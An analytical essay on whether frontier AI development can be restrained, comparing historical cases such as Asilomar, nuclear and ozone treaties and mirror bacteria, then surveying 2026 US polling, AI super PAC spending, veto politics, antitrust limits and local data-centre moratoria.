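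Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on their own research. But the scientists who called for the 1974 pause were asking to stop their own work, unlike most people who signed the 2023 pause letter. There was also little money at stake at first, though that soon changed. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the gene-cloning technique in November 1974, during the pause. In 1977, when laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, a researcher in San Francisco used genetic material that the NIH had not yet certified. His group learned of the breach but kept working with the results for a time before destroying them.

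In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, partly because economic interests had become stronger. AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did.

Since December 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life mostly uses just one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, say scientists may be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Early enthusiasts thought mirror organisms would be useful in industry because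 ordinary organisms could not infect or break them down, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts, but this resistance also makes them dangerous.

The warning spread quickly. MacKenzie, Black and Pal (2026) report in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed it in September 2025. Five months later, a Chinese arms-control association and an American non-profit jointly called for international safeguards. This is mildly encouraging for AI because it shows that Chinese and American experts can agree about a common danger. But two years of restraint prove little, because neither country expects to gain much from mirror bacteria and nobody can make them yet.

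*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes near-universal agreement that nobody should create mirror organisms, but a ban is still not simple. Researchers want mirror molecules for new medicines, so they have to decide how close to a living mirror cell their work may come. Current disease surveillance also could not detect such a cell, and MacKenzie and colleagues are proposing a test that could.

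### Human cloning and edited babies

Restraint appears to have worked for human cloning. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. The UN General Assembly called for bans in 2005, but its declaration is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

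Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that a single generation is too short a test. The record so far is indeed compatible with eventual failure. If the restraint had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 13% chance of lasting 100. But a limit that eventually fails can still last long enough to be useful. At the same failure rate, a limit would have a 67% chance of lasting the 20 years that ControlAI wants for its ban on superintelligence.

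Attempts to restrain gene editing have partly failed. Scientists had called for a ban on editing human embryos to produce children, in a campaign that *Trust in Science* compares to the one over recombinant DNA. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such editing a specific crime.

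The ban failed to prevent the first births, but the punishment probably discouraged imitators. Many parents who carry a genetic disease can also screen their embryos, so they have less reason to edit them. Grace noted in 2022 that countries had barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to hold back. But if the first developer to break a ban on superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a ban that only deterred later ones would be of little use.

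### Bombs, germs and spray cans

Nuclear weapons are a better test of the determinist argument because they are so valuable to the countries that have them. The United States made the first attempt to control them in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, but America would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from this, including that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's proposal has the same problem, since he asks China to slow down while the United States restricts China's supply of chips.

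Later agreements were more modest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout alarmed people, and these tests were easy to detect. The treaty allowed underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so the two superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after signing than before. OpenAI's shift of computing power between models in August 2026 was a similar move on a small scale.

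The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has worked better. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Most of the countries that started or considered a weapons programme gave it up. However, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the other five nuclear powers are allowed to keep their weapons. The closest equivalent in AI would be a deal that stopped everyone except today's leaders, but slowing the frontier would require restraining those leaders.

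The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union was able to join at the start and then secretly run an enormous weapons programme. Still, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, count 188 member states and find no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's 50 years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology held back bad actors and gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied. The Soviet programme is strong evidence against the claim that the rules held back bad actors. The United States lost little by complying, but mainly because biological weapons were of doubtful military use to a country that already had nuclear ones.

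The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to cut production, and later to end it almost completely. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could profit from the replacements. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. When illegal CFC production resumed in eastern China in the 2010s, scientists detected the chemical in the air, and emissions soon fell again.

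An AI moratorium that ends once researchers have solved safety would have few precedents among these treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined the main arms-control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear, biological and ozone treaties, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The agreements mostly set out how one country may leave. The recombinant DNA rules are a better model in this respect, because they included a procedure for making changes as evidence came in.

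### How AI compares

Five features seem to explain most of the differences between these cases.

| Technology | Substitutes | Visible harm | Producers | Ease of checking | Military or commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Other research | None | A small research community | Fairly easy | Low at first |
| Human cloning | Fertility treatment | Deaths and deformities in cloned animals | Few able clinics | Hard before a birth | Low |
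| Heritable gene editing | Embryo screening | Little | Many able laboratories | Hard before a birth | Low so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Protection by an ally | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and fallout | Few | Easy for large tests, harder for secret work | Very high |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Good | The ozone hole | Few | Easy | Moderate |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Ordinary bacteria | None | None yet | Hard | Low |
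| Strong encryption | Poor | Little | Anyone with the software | Very hard | High |
| Frontier AI | Existing models, in part | Break-ins, but no disaster | Few | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for small ones | Very high |

Restraint has worked best where the technology was worth little or had a good substitute. CFCs were a substantial business, but their makers could sell substitutes. Encryption was very hard to restrict because online businesses needed it and anyone could copy the software.

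Frontier AI looks most like nuclear weapons because few developers are at or near the frontier. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and the number is still small with the leading Chinese developers included. Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. This concentration makes it more feasible to create the chip registry that Scher and colleagues want.

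But an open-weight model is more like encryption software, since anyone can copy it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if someone created catastrophically dangerous AI, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. The small number of AI producers is the feature that most favours restraint, and it may be temporary.

Checking compliance is also harder than it was for CFCs. A data centre can train a dangerous model one week and serve ordinary customers the next, and the two uses look the same from outside, whereas no harmless activity looked like releasing CFCs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites this as a reason AI may need more monitoring than earlier technologies did, and acknowledges that a global halt has no perfect historical analogy.

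AI's value is the biggest obstacle to restraining it. Anthropic, just one of the companies developing AI, has told investors how it might come to be worth more than $2 trillion, and American leaders treat AI as a contest they must win. AI has caused visible harm, but not yet to many people. The break-ins of July 2026 changed what some executives asked for, but they were not comparable to the ozone hole or Hiroshima.

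Limits on AI may also have less room for failure. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Having nine nuclear states instead of 25 is a considerable achievement, but a limit that still allowed nine uncontrolled superintelligences would not be.

### How much these cases can prove

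A success rate calculated from the seven attempts would be unreliable, because writers choose such cases knowing how they ended, and someone looking for successes will find different cases from someone looking for failures. Many of the cases on Maas's list still need proper study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes only its three main cases as investigated and lists others, including CFCs, as merely plausible.

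Restraint may be more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned at the design stage. But some apparent restraint was probably just good engineering judgment. Early electric cars lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor, and nuclear-powered aircraft projects were expensive as well as dangerous.

Countries have given up a useful technology before, when they agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. It is much harder to show that they have ever given up one that offered an overwhelming and immediate advantage. The best evidence comes from the countries that abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, but many of them had a powerful ally to protect them. Neither the United States nor China has an ally that could protect it if the other builds superintelligence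 first.

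## What stands in the way politically

Even if China agreed to limit AI, American politicians would have to turn the agreement into law. Most leading developers are in the United States, and most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Yet by early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to restrain frontier AI.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

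Other questions get very different levels of agreement. In the same poll, about 80% said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans in the network's September poll wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

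Support seems to shrink as the question gets closer to an actual limit. Stopping AI means giving something up, whereas "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and people who think AI is moving too fast may disagree about what to do.

Pollsters can also combine different opinions in one answer. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That is good evidence of support for a moratorium, but it doesn't show how many people would still want a ban if superhuman AI were proven safe and controllable.

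### Why majorities have not produced a law

Politicians respond to opinions that change votes, and few people seem to choose a candidate mainly because of AI. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign. But Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". His claim is stronger if it includes data centres, which mattered in several important races.

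A small group with strong feelings about an issue can outweigh a much larger group with weak ones. Suppose 64% of voters want AI to slow down, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who promises a limit gains about 1.3% of the electorate. If a quarter of the 8% who think AI is developing too slowly would switch the other way, the candidate loses 2%. The switching rates are invented, but they show how a popular promise can lose more votes than it gains.

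Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Democrats led by only two points even though two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Voters' worries about AI also include jobs, electricity bills and pollution, so a legislator can respond to them without limiting any AI model. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate from January, has promised to protect consumers from energy costs linked to data centres. A law that did so could be popular and useful while leaving companies free to build superintelligence.

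### The industry's money

AI companies lobby legislators and spend on election campaigns. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so most of Meta's may have nothing to do with frontier AI. The sums are small for such large companies, but lobbyists can influence a bill cheaply by offering technical advice and draft wording to congressional staff who have little time to write their own.

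Campaign spending can also frighten legislators. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Two rival political networks are trying to shape AI regulation. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman is also among its biggest donors, which is hard to reconcile with his call in November for shared limits on superintelligence. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

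*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a super PAC's strategy of punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules. The strategy can also deter lawmakers the super PAC never attacks. If they see a colleague face millions of dollars of hostile advertising after writing an AI bill, some will decide to work on something else.

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, by spending more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give the industry a clear opponent of regulation.

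After that the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found shortly before the election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

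A super PAC can look more powerful than it is by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which the AI networks imitated, boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

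*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto and AI industries together lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, and spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups supplied about two-thirds of the two industries' total spending, so these losses are only partly a verdict on AI.

It was also a bad year for Republicans. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, so support for stronger safeguards was not enough for them to win. The results make the industry's threats less frightening, since a legislator can now point to expensive campaigns that failed. But they don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money or that they voted for limits.

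### An economy that depends on AI

AI investment gives politicians another reason to hesitate, because a limit could hurt growth and savings before anyone saw its benefits. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. This overstates how much growth depended on that investment, because America imports much of the equipment, and without the AI boom some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other uses.

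The stock market depends on AI even more visibly. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that since ChatGPT's launch, AI-related shares had produced 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Millions of Americans hold such shares through their pension funds, often without having chosen them.

Investors reacted to the midterms within two days. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Smith puts the loss in technology shares over several days at $2.5 trillion. By a common rule of thumb, people cut spending by about three cents for each dollar of share value they lose. A lasting loss of $2.5 trillion would therefore reduce spending by about $75 billion a year, or 0.25% of American output.

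That is a noticeable cost but not a recession, and fear of regulation caused only part of the fall. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says investors worried both that Congress would slow AI development and that the industry's huge investments might not pay off. If those investments don't pay off, share prices could fall just as far without any new law.

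Limits would not hurt every AI company equally. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. A rule that made every rival spend less on training could help both companies financially. But chipmakers and data-centre builders would lose sales, so they have more reason to fight it.

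### The veto and the divided parties

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump will still be president. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Congress can override his veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

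| Route | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers | He opposes mandatory rules |
| A clause in a bill that has to pass | Enough support for the whole bill | Negotiators can remove the clause |
| A congressional investigation | Control of a committee | It can expose a danger but not stop it |
| A state law | One legislature and usually a governor | Congress can override it |

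Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks Democrats could try to add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. The president can't veto one clause, so he would have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. This tactic has worked against Trump before. He vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days.

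The threat of a veto also affects what Congress tries to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat as a reason to write light rules that Trump might sign. Compulsory testing could perhaps be light enough, especially since Trump's own accord with the companies allows for later legislation, but a cap on capabilities almost certainly would not be.

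Democrats don't agree on what they want either. In June Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those willing to compromise and those wanting sweeping rules, after a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. Since then Sanders and Slotkin have called for a pause, while Lori Trahan is preparing bills on independent testing and liability. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Wimbish and Dayen ask why Democrats are panicking when they could use existing laws.

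Republicans are divided too. Vance and Sacks distrust the companies' requests for regulation, Bannon wants an executive order to slow AI down, and Jay Obernolte sponsors the FRONTIER Act. More than half of Republican voters think AI is developing too fast. But a Republican in Congress who votes to override Trump risks losing the next primary, and that may be a greater danger than disappointing voters who rarely choose a candidate based on AI.

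The new majority can at least demand information without the president's consent. In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI acting in unintended ways. They will be able to compel answers when they become committee chairs in January. Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Such hearings could build support for a law, particularly if they produce evidence as specific as the warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed.

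### The fight over state laws

Preemption, which stops states from making their own rules on a subject, has repeatedly complicated attempts to write a national AI law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

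Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a single national framework.

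Companies reasonably object to following different rules in 50 states. Developers release much the same model everywhere, so one large state's rules can affect the whole country. But if Congress replaces state laws with only weak duties, the public will have less protection than before. Amodei's November outline would let states go further than federal law in most areas, while Andreessen's network wants a national rulebook that states cannot exceed.

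This makes preemption the obvious thing to trade. Democrats could accept it in return for strong federal testing, and the industry could accept testing in return for uniform rules. But without a deal, both sides keep something they value. Democrats would still have the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and opponents of regulation would still face no national limit.

State laws may gradually change that calculation. Cappelletti reports that in September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. The more such laws companies face, the more they should be willing to concede for a national standard, so safety advocates have good reason not to accept preemption early and for few concessions.

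### Antitrust law

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down without involving Congress, but such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output, because customers usually pay more and get less. A promise by five laboratories to postpone their next models could closely resemble an agreement to limit output.

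Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said they had to stop competing for the sake of public safety.

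There is good reason for this strictness, because an agreement to hold back technology can protect an industry at the public's expense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting guilt. A judge may find it hard to tell such a case from a sincere effort to prevent a catastrophe.

No court has ruled on a slowdown in AI, so the risk depends on what the companies agree to do:

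1. **Acting alone.** A company can postpone its own model, as Anthropic has done, without any agreement.
2. **Sharing safety research.** Common tests and warnings about dangerous behaviour are probably lawful if the companies don't use them to coordinate prices or releases.
3. **Agreeing on dates or limits.** A joint promise not to train or release a model is much riskier.
4. **Obeying a law.** If Congress required a waiting period, companies would comply with it separately and would not need to agree with one another.

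Government encouragement alone would not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to limit development. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. The Justice Department can now tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a plan. But customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and customers who won could collect three times their losses.

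Congress can grant an antitrust exemption, and has done so for a public purpose before. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to agree on guidelines for reducing violence in their programmes. An AI exemption could work similarly if it covered only safety limits, required a regulator to approve each agreement, and expired unless Congress renewed it. The Defense Production Act also protects some voluntary agreements that the government supervises for national defence, though using a law meant to increase production to slow it down would be a stretch.

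A new exemption would also need Trump's signature, so it would not avoid the main obstacle. But signing one would be a much smaller step for him than signing a compulsory limit. He has already praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu, and an exemption would let them do more of it.

### Data centres: the limits that pass

While Congress hesitated over AI models, local governments were stopping construction of the data centres that run them. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November researchers affiliated with the University of Virginia had found more than 300 local moratoria on data centres in force across 45 states. Local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The researchers had found only 28 from September.

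*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters sided with limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the November midterms. Some measures banned large data centres or paused permits, and others required public approval for big projects. Over the year, voters decided 47 measures and chose limits in 46. The 13 measures that would have supported development got an average of 20.2% of the vote.

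People mostly gave practical reasons, to do with their bills and their neighbourhoods. The usual reasons for the moratoria that followed residents' complaints were electricity rates, water use and other costs. A Gallup survey in March found that 71% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. The most common objection was excessive use of resources. Some voters may still have wanted a pause on AI itself, as Krueger claims.

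A data centre is much easier to oppose than a frontier model:

| | A local data centre | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden | Identifiable neighbours | Possibly everyone |
| When they would notice it | During construction, or on the next electricity bill | Perhaps only after an accident |
| Who can stop it | A town council or local voters | Congress, or several governments together |
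| What opponents give up | Some jobs and tax revenue | Possible medical and economic benefits |

The political economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Normally this helps companies, because each one cares more about a regulation than any single customer does. But a proposed data centre creates a small group of opponents who also have a lot at stake. These neighbours can meet in a school hall, collect signatures and see whether they have won. As of September, citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled.

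Councils also already have the power to decide how land is used, so they can restrict data centers without defining superintelligence or negotiating with China. Many acted before any developer had applied to build one. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 after the midterms to extend its pause until June 30, 2027, although the city had no active project.

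Such limits are harder to pass at a higher level. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). But in August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow. In Ohio, campaigners for a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, though Ohio towns passed many local limits in November. A state government has to consider jobs and tax revenue across the whole state, while a town can hope that the data centre will go somewhere else.

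A developer who loses a data centre site to a local moratorium can usually look for another. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 300 moratoria cover less than 1% of them. The moratoria matter more than that percentage suggests, because far fewer places have enough land and electricity for a large data centre. Even where a moratorium stops construction, chips that are already running can keep training new models.

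Most of the restrictions are also temporary. The most common length is one year, and many will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. Local governments had extended at least 25 of the 126 restrictions whose terms the researchers had recorded. Companies could also win people over by paying for their own power stations and using less water. Voters in Perry, Ohio, chose a similar compromise by requiring financial guarantees from developers who receive tax incentives. If such deals spread, they could reduce the burden data centres place on nearby communities without slowing AI at all.

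The federal government still favours building data centres. Trump wrote in August that communities opposing them would "end up being backwards and poor", and on December 3 he signed a bipartisan law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. The law will have a limited effect on this dispute, because data centres usually don't need federal permits.

### What has moved politicians

Warnings from inside the AI companies have recently had more effect than opinion polls. On November 24 Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to its reporters. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted their employers to stop training new models.

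Four senators responded publicly within about a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies immediately. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up, and Sanders repeated his demand for a pause. Slotkin called for a pause less than two weeks later.

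These warnings are persuasive because the people giving them know the systems and often stand to lose money if development slows. Politicians also find it easier to cite an alarmed engineer than to defend their own forecast about superintelligence. But three of the four senators did not ask for a halt to development. All four also belong to or vote with the party that did not control Congress, and it is easier to demand immediate action when the other party decides what comes to a vote.

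The 2028 presidential race may keep AI limits on the political agenda. Several possible Democratic candidates, including Newsom and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, have published AI plans. Moore thinks voters hate AI because they fear losing control. If candidates start competing to restrain AI more, the issue could begin to decide votes in a primary, where a small number of committed people has the most influence.

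Many people still expect Congress to act only after a serious accident. Ed Mills thinks a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people expect. American drug law developed this way. A bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

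The July break-ins were evidently not serious enough to do the same for AI, probably because most voters never felt their effects. States have passed disclosure and audit laws without a disaster, so legislation does not always require one. A binding limit on development is more likely to require one, because it would cost the industry far more.

Waiting for an accident is a poor strategy even if the prediction is right. The first accident big enough to move Congress might also be too big to recover from, and a smaller one could lead to a law that covers only that kind of failure. The 1938 drug law required companies to prove that their medicines were safe, but not that they worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after another drug, thalidomide, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. Both times, legislators were already working on a bill when the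 disaster gave them the votes to pass it.
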